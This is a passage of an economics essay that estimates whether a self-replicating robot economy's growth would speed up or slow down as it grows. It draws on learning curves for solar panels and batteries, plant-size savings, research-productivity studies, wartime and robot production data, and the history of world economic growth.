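Total costs matter most for a robot economy. In the two datasets that measure them, each doubling of experience lowered costs by only 4% to 7%, which gives a scale exponent between +0.05 and +0.11. At that pace, the growth rate would double only after 9 to 18 doublings, compared with Forethought's one to five.

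The contract estimate is shaky because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, though the data were too noisy to rule out their original figure. The wartime data may also understate what experience can do over a longer period, because factories mostly made fixed designs, whereas a robot maker could redesign its product after every few thousand units.

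Unit costs also fell by about 5% a year regardless of experience. An economy that doubled every year would therefore gain another 5% per doubling, which would add about 0.07 to the exponent. If its doubling time fell to three months, the gain would shrink to just over 1% per doubling.

The rest of the gain could come from practice or from the rate of production, but the distinction matters less because both grow with the economy. The evidence on which one is responsible is mixed. Labour hours per B-17 rose by 39% when Boeing cut production in late 1944, although its workers had more experience than ever. But hours per vehicle for a Ford armoured car kept falling after monthly output dropped, and Lafond and colleagues find little effect from monthly output across all their data.

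### Solar panels, batteries and robots

Solar panels have one of the longest and steepest experience curves. According to Max Roser of Our World in Data, their inflation-adjusted price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, or about 20% for each doubling of installed capacity. By 2025, Chinese panels sold for about $0.10 per watt, but several of the largest makers were losing money, so costs had fallen by less than prices.

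Battery prices have fallen similarly. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found that between 1992 and 2016, the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 20% each time the cumulative market doubled. In the research firm BloombergNEF's 2025 survey, battery packs cost an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour, 8% less than a year earlier and over 90% less than in 2010.

These gains came mainly from research rather than from repeating the same work. Ziegler, Trancik and Juhyun Song attribute more than half of the fall in battery costs to research, especially in chemistry and materials. Trancik and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion for solar panels between 1980 and 2012, though larger factories became more important after 2001. A robot economy that kept building the same panel to an unchanged design would probably save much less than 20% per doubling.

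Robot prices are falling quickly, but they are hard to compare. Forethought thinks that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The one-year figure reflects a Goldman Sachs estimate that the cost of humanoids had recently fallen by 40% in a year, when the bank had forecast 15% to 20%. Unitree's H1 humanoid sold for about $90,000 in 2023, its G1 for $16,000 in 2024 and its R1 for $5,900 in 2025. But the H1 is about 1.8 metres tall and the other two are under 1.4 metres, so much of the price difference is due to their smaller size.

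Even a collapse in robot prices would have little effect on the doubling time. In Binder's model, free robots and computing would raise the growth rate by only about 8%. Cheaper solar power and batteries matter more. Even at the prices in his modest forecast for 2030, a solar-powered economy would grow about a fifth faster.

### Why larger plants cost less per unit

Costs can also fall as plants get bigger. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much liquid but has only four times the surface area. If its walls stay the same thickness, it needs half as much steel per litre. A larger plant can also use the same control system and much of the same design work as a small one.

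Engineers often estimate these savings with the *six-tenths rule*, under which the cost of a plant rises with the 0.6th power of its capacity. Doubling the capacity raises the total cost by 52% and lowers the cost per unit of capacity by 24%. The exponent varies between types of equipment. A high-pressure vessel needs thicker walls as it gets wider, so the steel it needs rises as fast as its volume and the saving on steel disappears.

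Plants can't keep getting bigger, because large parts become difficult to cast, lift and transport, and a breakdown stops more production. Oil tankers passed 500,000 tonnes in the 1970s, but few ports were deep enough for them, and most of today's largest tankers carry about 300,000 tonnes. Once a plant reaches the largest practical size, an economy can double capacity only by building a second plant, which costs as much as the first.

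Suppose a robot economy starts with plants an eighth of the largest practical size and enlarges them to that size during its first three doublings. If half its capital follows the six-tenths rule, its growth rate rises by 39%. The scale exponent is +0.16 during those three doublings and zero afterwards, so it averages about +0.05 over ten doublings. An economy that already has full-sized plants gains nothing from this. Experience curves fitted to past data usually include savings from plant size, because plants grew as cumulative output did, so adding the experience and scale exponents would count those savings twice.

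Fast growth also makes large plants less attractive if they take longer to build. Suppose a plant of twice the size saves 24% per unit but leaves its capital idle for six months longer on average. In an economy growing at 0.7 per year, that capital could have grown by 42% elsewhere in those six months. Two small plants would then be about 7% cheaper than the large one.

### Whether materials set a floor

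The cost of a machine can fall below what its materials cost today. Part of the price of steel covers the trucks, furnaces and power plants needed to make it, so steel gets cheaper if those become cheaper to build. Machines can also use less material. Solar cells needed about 16 grams of silicon per watt in the early 2000s and need roughly 2 grams now.

Physical limits are firmer. The chemistry of today's aluminium smelting process requires at least 6 megawatt-hours per tonne, about 40% of what smelters use now. Energy use per tonne could therefore fall at a 20% learning rate for only about four doublings of cumulative output. Likewise, engineers can remove surplus steel from a bridge or a factory frame, but they must leave enough to carry the load.

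If these limits fix a quarter of the cost of capital and the rest falls by 20% per doubling, the growth rate could at most quadruple, so a doubling time that starts at one year could never fall below three months. The scale exponent would average +0.16 over the first ten doublings and then approach zero.

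## Whether improvements become harder to find

Both research and practice lower costs, but the easiest discoveries may come first. A robot economy would then need more and more research for each improvement to its machines, though it would also have more and more machines to do that research.

### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines *research productivity* as the growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy's productivity, divided by the number of researchers. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so spending on laboratories raises the count too. If 1,000 researchers raise productivity by 2% a year, and a generation later the same growth takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

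For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in almost every area they studied.

| Case | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
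|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Output from the same inputs | 5% | 14 years |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 7% | 10 years |
| Main US crops | Yield per acre | about 5% | 14 years |
| New drugs | Number approved | 3.5% | 20 years |
| US companies | Mostly sales and market value | 8% to 10% | 7 to 9 years |

Yearly declines in research productivity can be misleading, because productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far more. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of transistors took only a fifth of a doubling of effort.

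To keep US productivity growing at 1.7% a year, research effort would have to grow by about 5% a year. At those rates, effort doubles every 14 years and productivity every 41, so each doubling of productivity takes about three doublings of effort. This ratio matters more for a robot economy than the yearly rates do.

### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions whether percentage growth per researcher is the right benchmark. Suppose a research team always adds 2 units to productivity. That is a 2% gain when productivity is 100 but 1% when it is 200, so by this benchmark research productivity halves even though the team adds just as much. For a robot economy, though, percentages are the right measure, because its growth rate is proportional to its productivity.

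A more serious objection is that the measure treats slow growth as a sign of few ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate growth from ideas by matching US companies to their patents from 1977 onwards. Research spending tripled over the period while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per research dollar rose. A company that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. Throughout the period, companies whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. The growth that patents don't explain fell, and Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be learning less from each other's ideas. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas.

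Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research doubled among US manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. They also argue that if research productivity had fallen by 8% to 10% a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but they increased them. However, budgets could rise even if research productivity fell, because an invention that saves a cent per product is worth more to a company that sells more products. Ando and colleagues attribute the slow growth of overall productivity to rivalry, since better research also makes competitors' products obsolete sooner. Nokia, for example, stopped developing cheap smartphones when Apple and Google brought out better ones.

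None of these studies contradicts the finding that the country as a whole now gets less growth per researcher. They differ on the cause, which affects how much extra researchers could achieve. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding enough AI researchers would restore rapid growth. (One of Fort's co-authors works for the group.) If ideas are plentiful but spread slowly between companies, extra researchers would help less. In a robot economy, ideas would still spread slowly between rival owners, though not between plants with the same owner.

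### A model of harder ideas

Economists often describe progress with a formula of this kind:

growth rate of productivity = c × R / A^β

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the US record suggests that it is about 3. At that value, if research effort stayed constant, each doubling of productivity would cut its growth rate to an eighth, so the second doubling would take eight times as long as the first. To keep productivity growing steadily, research effort has to rise eightfold (three doublings) each time productivity doubles.

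If machines do the research in a robot economy, and a fixed share of them works in laboratories, three doublings of the capital stock raise research effort eightfold. By the US ratio, productivity then doubles, so each machine helps build new ones twice as fast. The growth rate therefore doubles with every three doublings of the stock, or rises by 26% with each one, which gives a scale exponent of +0.33. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take 4.4 years.

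This slightly overstates the effect, because the ratio comes from a period of steady growth. When doubling times shrink, researchers have less time in each doubling. Solving the equations for the stock and productivity together gives a long-run exponent of 1/(β + 1), or +0.25. The exponent is +0.33 only if research effort grows with output, which rises faster than the stock because the machines in the laboratories improve too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still need to measure.

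The table shows the exponents for other values of β, with no other force speeding up or slowing down growth.

| Doublings of effort per doubling of productivity (β) | Exponent if effort grows with output | Exponent if effort grows with the stock | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 | 4.4 to 5.2 |
| 6 | +0.17 | +0.14 | 6.3 to 6.7 |
| 10 | +0.10 | +0.09 | 7.5 to 7.7 |

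Under this formula, the acceleration slows as ideas become harder to find, but it never stops, because research effort grows with the economy. Even if each doubling of productivity took ten doublings of research effort, doubling times would still shrink a little.

Adding +0.33 to the +0.32 that a 20% learning rate gives would be a mistake, because it would count some gains twice. When chemists improve a solar cell and the panel gets cheaper, both the experience curve and the ideas model include that improvement. The sum of +0.65 would make the growth rate rise by 57% per doubling instead of about 26%. The +0.33 also calls for caution on its own, because Bloom and colleagues divide all of the economy's productivity growth by research effort, which credits researchers with gains that came from practice on the factory floor.

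The other reason is that past research mostly aimed to save labour. Binder finds that US industry has become worse at copying its own capital since 1947, even though measured productivity rose over the same decades. The exponent therefore applies only if researchers in a robot economy are as good at saving equipment, materials and energy as past researchers were at saving labour.

### Progress in factories and their machines

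Output per hour in US manufacturing was roughly flat from about 2010 to the early 2020s, after growing by about 3% a year over the previous two decades, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. National Science Foundation surveys show that manufacturers' research spending rose by more than half between 2010 and 2021, before adjusting for inflation. Taken at face value, these figures would put research productivity close to zero.

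That reading is too harsh, because much of the earlier growth came from computers and electronics. Statisticians count a faster chip as more output, and American companies have since moved much of this production abroad. Output per hour is also a poor measure of how much equipment a factory needs. Still, the record doesn't support the idea that more research automatically makes factories better.

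Inventive effort has also moved away from manufacturing companies. According to Fort and colleagues, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents (those that differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones) fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s. Some of this drop may reflect companies that still design physical products but no longer own factories. In a robot economy, researchers could return to machinery, where some easy improvements may remain because the field was neglected.

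Progress in machines has been uneven. Large electric motors already turn about 95% of their electricity into motion, so they can't become much more efficient, but they can become much lighter. In 2025 the British company YASA reported a prototype motor that weighs under 13 kilograms and can briefly produce 750 kilowatts. An ordinary industrial motor of that power weighs several tonnes, though it can run at full power all day. Lighter motors need less copper and steel, which helps a robot economy more than a final percentage point of efficiency.

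Gears have changed more slowly. Many robot joints still use the strain-wave gear that the American inventor Walton Musser developed in the 1950s, in which a flexible toothed cup turns inside a rigid ring. Manufacturers have made it cheaper and longer-lasting, but nobody has found a clearly better replacement.

Machine tools best fit the idea that improvements become harder to find. Engineering textbooks reprint a comparison in which a cut that took about 100 minutes with the carbon-steel tools of 1900 took about six minutes with the carbide tools of the 1930s and about one minute by the end of the century. Cutting speed therefore doubled four times in the first three or four decades, but fewer than three times in the next six.

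### How close materials are to their limits

The ideas model has no upper limit, but thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material such as metal from natural raw materials, whatever process a plant uses. Binder compares this minimum with actual energy use for 123 materials. The best steel and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

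Researchers could halve the energy used to produce these metals only about once more, however much research they did. Getting closer to the limit also usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, so a plant that uses less energy can need more capital and slow growth.

Production of some other materials is much further from its minimum energy use but no easier to improve. Most of the energy used to produce copper goes into crushing and grinding rock, while the minimum covers only the chemistry. Titanium producers still use an energy-intensive process from the mid-twentieth century because every attempt to replace it has failed.

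Better design can save more energy than better processing. Redesign cut the energy payback time of Binder's fast-growing solar power system from about a year to 10.4 days. If every material in it took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to process, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days. The redesign therefore halved the payback time about five times, while perfect processing would halve it fewer than two more times. A robot economy could gain a lot by redesigning its machines, but those gains are also limited.

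### Help from other fields

A field that runs short of ideas may get new ones from other fields. For example, gear designers can use better simulation software, and metallurgists can use AI to search for alloys. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Progress also raises output, which pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

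Links between research fields can make progress speed up even when neither field could sustain it alone. Suppose a doubling of software quality gives software researchers better tools, which lead to a further 0.7 of a doubling. That leads to 0.49 of a doubling, then 0.34, and progress fades. Suppose hardware research behaves the same way on its own, but each field also gains half a doubling whenever the other doubles. If both fields double, each improves by 1.2 doublings in the next round and 1.44 in the round after that, so progress speeds up.

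In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation uses trends in AI progress, which has been far faster than progress in gears or smelting, so the result is better evidence about the direction of change than about its timing. Using a related framework, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but may not cause one by itself.

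Running AI may itself bring increasing returns. Epoch AI points out that a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies, and it can also train a better model that does more work per chip. Epoch AI writes this as

output = constant × I × T^c

where I is the computing power used to run the model, T is the computing used to train it, and c is around 1, though very uncertain. Doubling both therefore raises output about fourfold. In an imaginary economy where AIs make chips and chips are the only capital, every doubling of the stock multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, which gives a scale exponent of about +1.

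The exponent would be much smaller for a robot economy, which consists mostly of buildings and machinery, so reducing the computing needed for the same work would barely speed up its growth. The gain could be larger if better models also designed better machines, but that is the same research effect again. Epoch AI also expects the gains to end after some number of doublings, since even the best-trained model needs some computing for every task.

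### Experiments take time

All these models assume that enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it, test it and then use the results to choose the next one. Two teams that start at the same time may also make the same discovery, in which case the second team's work adds almost nothing.

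When researchers duplicate each other's work, the exponent is lower, even without a hard limit on speed. The US ratio of three doublings to one doesn't show how much faster research goes when twice as many people work on it at once. If doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, the exponent implied by the same record is +0.20 instead of +0.25.

Trammell calls the tools that let researchers divide up their work *parallelization technology*. For example, an accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test a thousand layouts at once. If such tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, progress can still accelerate, but later. If they improve too slowly, technology grows only at a steady exponential rate. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of these tools,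 so history gives little guidance about an economy with billions of researchers.

Suppose testing limits productivity growth to 20% a year, however many researchers there are. While the economy doubles every year, the exponent is +0.29. Once the doubling time has fallen to three months, productivity improves by only 5% per doubling, and the exponent is +0.07. The fall from one year to three months takes about seven years and fifteen doublings, compared with six doublings at a constant exponent of +0.33.

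Wear tests are hard to speed up. Proving that a gear lasts 20,000 hours takes more than two years of continuous running, and an economy that doubles every year would be almost five times as large by then. Testing a thousand gears at once reveals rare early failures but not what happens in the second year. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads and higher temperatures, but this can cause failures that would never occur in normal use. In an economy growing that fast, they would often expect to replace the machine within a year, so they could stop the test then.

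## How far past industries slowed as they grew

A past industry's growth record includes the combined effect of every force, from poorer ore to better machines, while estimating each force separately could miss something important. Many industries grew quickly when small and more slowly later. Whether a robot economy would do the same depends on why those industries slowed.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

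The standard formula for S-shaped growth is the logistic equation:

yearly growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the industry's size, L is its ceiling, and k is its growth rate while it is still tiny. When the industry reaches half its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k. The amount it adds each year peaks at that point and then shrinks. The table shows three industries that start at a size of 1 and at first double every year.

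| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

The two industries with ceilings differ in size by little more than 1% after four years, which is less than the error in most production statistics, but after fourteen years one is more than six times as large as the other.

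In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain that early data give a good estimate of the initial growth rate but hardly any information about what will later slow the growth. Even perfect early measurements may not reveal the ceiling, because if a shortage begins only at half the ceiling, growth is exactly exponential until then. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. It did not, and most later forecasts of an imminent peak have also failed. A paper published in July 2020 predicted about 14 million Covid infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

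Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that they flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Exponential curves tend to predict too much growth. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues fitted exponential and logistic (S-shaped) curves to data up to 2015 and compared their predictions with what happened. In 2023, onshore wind supplied 7% of the world's electricity and solar panels 5.3%. The exponential curves predicted 13% and 12%, and the logistic curves 5% and 1.5%.

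### Saturated demand, costlier supply and overstretched networks

An industry can slow because its customers have enough of its product. Once nearly every adult has a mobile phone, makers sell mostly replacements. Growth can also slow because each extra unit costs more to make, or because the industry's suppliers can't keep up. Prices help distinguish these causes, since saturated demand pushes prices down and leaves factories idle, while supply problems push prices up. Only supply problems bear on whether a robot economy's doubling time lengthens, because that economy would be its own main customer.

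Animals have supply networks that fall behind as they grow. In 2001 the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist described an animal's growth as

growth in mass = a × m^(3/4) − b × m

where m is the animal's mass. The first term represents the energy that its blood vessels deliver, and the second is the energy that its existing cells need for upkeep. West, Brown and Enquist argue that the way blood vessels branch makes delivery rise with only the 3/4 power of mass. If an animal doubles in mass, its energy supply rises by 68% while its upkeep doubles. It stops growing when upkeep takes all the energy.

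This kind of growth slows from the beginning, unlike logistic growth. If an animal starts at 1/1,024 of its adult mass, its growth rate falls by 19% over the first doubling and by 79% over the first six doublings, an average scale exponent of −0.37. In an economy with such a network, the slowdown would be visible early.

Biologists still argue about the 3/4 power. An animal is also a poor model for an economy that can copy whole districts, because an animal has to supply every cell from one heart, while a robot economy can build a second port and power plant. Bacteria also avoid the problem by dividing, and they keep doubling at a steady rate while food lasts. The equation that Bettencourt and colleagues use for cities has the same form as the one for animals, but its exponent can be above 1, which makes growth speed up. The animal model is more relevant to shared networks that copying can't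 replace, such as the shipping routes that bring copper from a few regions.

### Why robot makers grow at such different speeds

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production of five types of robot has grown since 2022.

| Type | 2025 production | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
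| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The apparent tendency in the table for larger industries to grow more slowly depends on which types of robot one compares. Comparing humanoids with arms gives a scale exponent of about −0.8. Comparing arms with wheeled robots gives +0.2, because makers of wheeled robots produce nearly 60 times as many units as makers of arms and still grow faster.

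The types also differ in age and in who buys them. Arms are an old product, and factories were already making close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. Most humanoids still can't do much useful work, so customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Their makers also started from a few hundred units, and growing from hundreds to thousands is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Five types are too few to separate the effects of age, size and demand.

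Old industries can speed up again when demand changes. Sales of robot arms had been flat for a long time, but they began growing again in the 2010s because China's factories expanded. Production of robotic lawn mowers, a small part of the mature wheeled-robot category, is growing by over 300% a year. Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoids will keep doubling every six months. In their main scenario, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027.

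### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière collected growth figures from wars to estimate how quickly robot makers could respond to a surge in demand. The table converts their figures into doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
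| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | No growth | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | No growth | 16 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |

Denain and Rivière label the drone figures in the table as world production of the small attack drones that pilots steer by camera, but they also report that production of these drones rose from a few workshops to over 2 million a year. At the table's growth rate, production would take more than 20 years to rise from 5,000 to 2 million, so the figures probably describe a broader category of drones.

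In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same change would cut the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots, and to 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

These cases show that factories can double their output of complicated machines in less than a year, but they are weak evidence about how size affects growth. Governments converted car plants and moved workers from other industries, which a whole economy can't do. Output also fell as soon as the orders stopped. US aircraft production roughly doubled in 1941, rose by about 80% in each of the next two years, and rose by only 12% in 1944. By then the armed forces had most of the aircraft they wanted, and factories were building more heavy bombers, each of which took far more work than a small trainer.

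Robot makers would first have to build factories. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months, which helps most in Western countries, where a new plant takes two years or more. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take around 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. The car industry employs millions, so finding these workers would delay growth rather than stop it.

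Precision gears are a tighter limit. Enough are made now for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gears each. But gear makers don't need the clean rooms that chip makers do, and Denain and Rivière think gear output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand. If that took three years, output would double every 7 to 11 months. The gear shortage is therefore probably temporary.

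Denain and Rivière think makers could plausibly produce 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. The wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million. All these estimates assume that people run the factories, so they leave out the effect of robots building robots.

### Solar panels, electric cars and Chinese steel

Three recent industries have grown through several doublings. The figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency for solar panels, the International Energy Agency for electric cars (including plug-in hybrids), and the World Steel Association for steel.

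| Industry | Size | Successive doubling times (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, total world capacity in gigawatts | 40 (2010), 225 (2015), 720 (2020), 1,860 (2024) | 2.0, 3.0, 2.9 |
| Electric cars, yearly world sales in millions | 0.12 (2012), 0.75 (2016), 3 (2020), 10 (2022), 17 (2024) | 1.5, 2.0, 1.2, 2.6 |
| Chinese steel, yearly output in millions of tonnes | 66 (1990), 128 (2000), 355 (2005), 639 (2010), 1,065 (2020) | 10.5, 3.4, 5.9, 13.6 |

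Solar panels, electric cars and Chinese steel all grew more slowly in the last period than at their fastest, but none slowed steadily. Electric car sales grew fastest after 2020, when they were already in the millions, and Chinese steel output grew much faster after a slow decade. Comparing the first and last periods gives a scale exponent of about −0.15 for both solar panels and electric cars. For steel, comparing 2000–2005 with 2010–2020 gives about −1. By 2024 Chinese steel output had fallen to about 1,005 million tonnes.

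Prices suggest weak demand caused much of the slowing. Chinese steel mills had spare capacity after the country's housing boom ended, and in 2024 they exported more than 110 million tonnes. Carmakers in China have fought a price war over electric models, and solar panel makers have sold at a loss. None of these industries slowed mainly because its product became more expensive to make. However, solar developers also had to wait for grid connections, a supply problem that a robot economy could also face.

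These industries are also a biased sample, because they are well known for having grown unusually fast. Exceptional growth usually slows, whatever its cause, so a list of such industries will tend to show a slowdown. The list also leaves out industries that failed while they were small.

### Wind and solar power across many countries

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues did a more systematic study, *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021). They started with the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity, and fitted S-curves to the countries where wind or solar power was already growing steadily. More than half the countries had reached that stage, which usually begins at about 1% of electricity supply. In most of those, yearly additions had stopped rising.

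At its fastest, a typical country added enough onshore wind power each year to supply 0.8% of its electricity, and the middle half of countries added between 0.6% and 1.1%. For solar power, the typical figure was 0.6%. Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that countries that started later expanded these sources no faster, and seemed to expand solar power more slowly, even though they could buy cheaper and better equipment. Its explanation is that the political and economic conditions that delayed these countries also held back their growth later.

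When an industry adds the same amount each year, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before, which corresponds to a scale exponent of −1. If an industry's share of a country's supply rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, it goes from 1% to 2% in 15 months, from 2% to 4% in two and a half years, and from 4% to 8% in five years.

There are good reasons to doubt that a robot economy would slow like this. A country needs only so much electricity, so wind and solar power eventually have to replace other plants instead of meeting new demand. Governments can also start or stop growth by changing subsidies. Jakhmola and colleagues found that wind and solar power grow in bursts in many countries. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, one or the other grew faster after an apparent peak than before it, so the S-curves had put the slowdown too early there. Worldwide, solar power's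 yearly additions are still rising. According to the energy think tank Ember, solar power's share of electricity rose from 5.5% in 2023 to 6.9% in 2024. That rise of 1.4 percentage points is more than twice the typical peak yearly rise that Cherp and colleagues measured.

A robot economy would face some of the same obstacles. Jakhmola and colleagues list competition for land, the difficulty of fitting new plants into the grid, and local opposition, all of which can get worse as an industry grows. But the data don't show how much of the slowing these obstacles caused.

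Cherp and colleagues measured growth only where a technology had taken off, so their results describe how successful industries slow. Jakhmola and colleagues also tested their method on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones, which they chose as very different technologies that spread at different speeds. But all three had largely finished spreading. An industry at that stage has slowed by definition, so these cases can't show how often industries slow.

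### The long acceleration of the world economy

The world economy's growth sped up for most of its history. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings must have taken thousands of years. He fitted a scale exponent of +0.55 to this record, while the exponents for solar panels and steel are negative.

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and in his preferred model it would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Hunting and farming each lasted about eight or nine doublings. On this reading, the exponent was near zero within each period, and the growth rate jumped when a new way of producing things took over.

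Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that modern growth could reflect either continuous acceleration, in which larger economies grow faster because of their size, or the arrival of a new growth mode. Under Hanson's model, a robot economy could be another new mode, with a very short but constant doubling time.

Hanson also used the earlier jumps in growth to predict the next one. The May 2000 version of his paper estimates a doubling time of about two weeks, and the December version gives it in days. Two or three past transitions are too few to support such a forecast. His model implied that industry would dominate by 2020 and that growth would approach a six-year doubling time, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

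The early data are poor. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the widely used population figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. Researchers estimate early output by multiplying such figures by an assumed income per person. For example, Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 each.

Still, errors of this kind are too small to remove the acceleration. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, Roodman's series doubles about every 1,300 years on average. Even if the 10,000 BCE figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average is between about 1,000 and 2,100 years, far longer than any recent doubling time. But better data could change the shape of the curve, and with it whether a smooth rise or a few jumps fits better.

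The acceleration has also stopped, at least for now. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits an accelerating curve to world output from the year 1000 to 1955. The curve reaches infinity in 1972, but output left it in about 1955 and has grown roughly exponentially since. Roodman finds a similar change. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations he ran from earlier data, but growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts.

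Machines that replace workers might restart the acceleration, but long-run economic history doesn't guarantee this. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed as the resources ran out.

### An economy that buys its own machines

Most past industries were small parts of a larger economy. They hired workers whom other industries had trained, borrowed other people's savings and sold to people who wanted a limited amount of any product. A robot economy would make its own workers and buy most of its own output. If it had twice as many mines, it would need twice as many trucks, so demand for trucks would keep growing as long as owners reinvested. The slowdown in phone sales or Chinese steel is therefore poor evidence about whether a robot economy's growth would slow.

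Outside help also makes small industries grow faster than they could on their own. Suppose a robot economy can grow at 0.69 per year from its own output, and investors from the old economy add another $30 billion of machines each year. When its capital is worth $10 billion, it grows at about 3.7 per year. By the time its capital is worth $1 trillion, the same $30 billion adds only 0.03 to the growth rate, which has fallen to 0.72 per year. Anyone who ignored the outside money would calculate a scale exponent of −0.36, even though the machines' ability to copy themselves had not changed.

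Hanson observes that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow when the size of the whole economy limits them, but that very rarely one transforms the economy instead. A robot economy could be an exception because it could supply the inputs that usually run short, though it would still need land, ore and somewhere to release its heat.

Fast growth in East Asia is a closer comparison in one respect, because it came partly from copying methods that already worked. In Asterisk's debate, Besiroglu uses the double-digit growth of China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong as evidence that very fast growth is possible. But these economies also moved farmers into factories and sold much of their output abroad, and their growth slowed as they caught up with richer countries. China's official growth rate fell from about 10% a year in the 2000s to about 5% recently. A robot economy that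 copied its own factories would not run out of methods to copy, but it would need new methods to make up for worse sites and ores.

Large national economies are a better test of whether size slows growth, because they supply most of their own inputs. US output has grown about 20-fold since 1929, or just over four doublings, while output per person kept growing at close to 2% a year. Better technology was therefore enough to offset any slowdown caused by size. But those doublings averaged about 22 years each, giving engineers far more time to find improvements than they would have in an economy that doubled every year.
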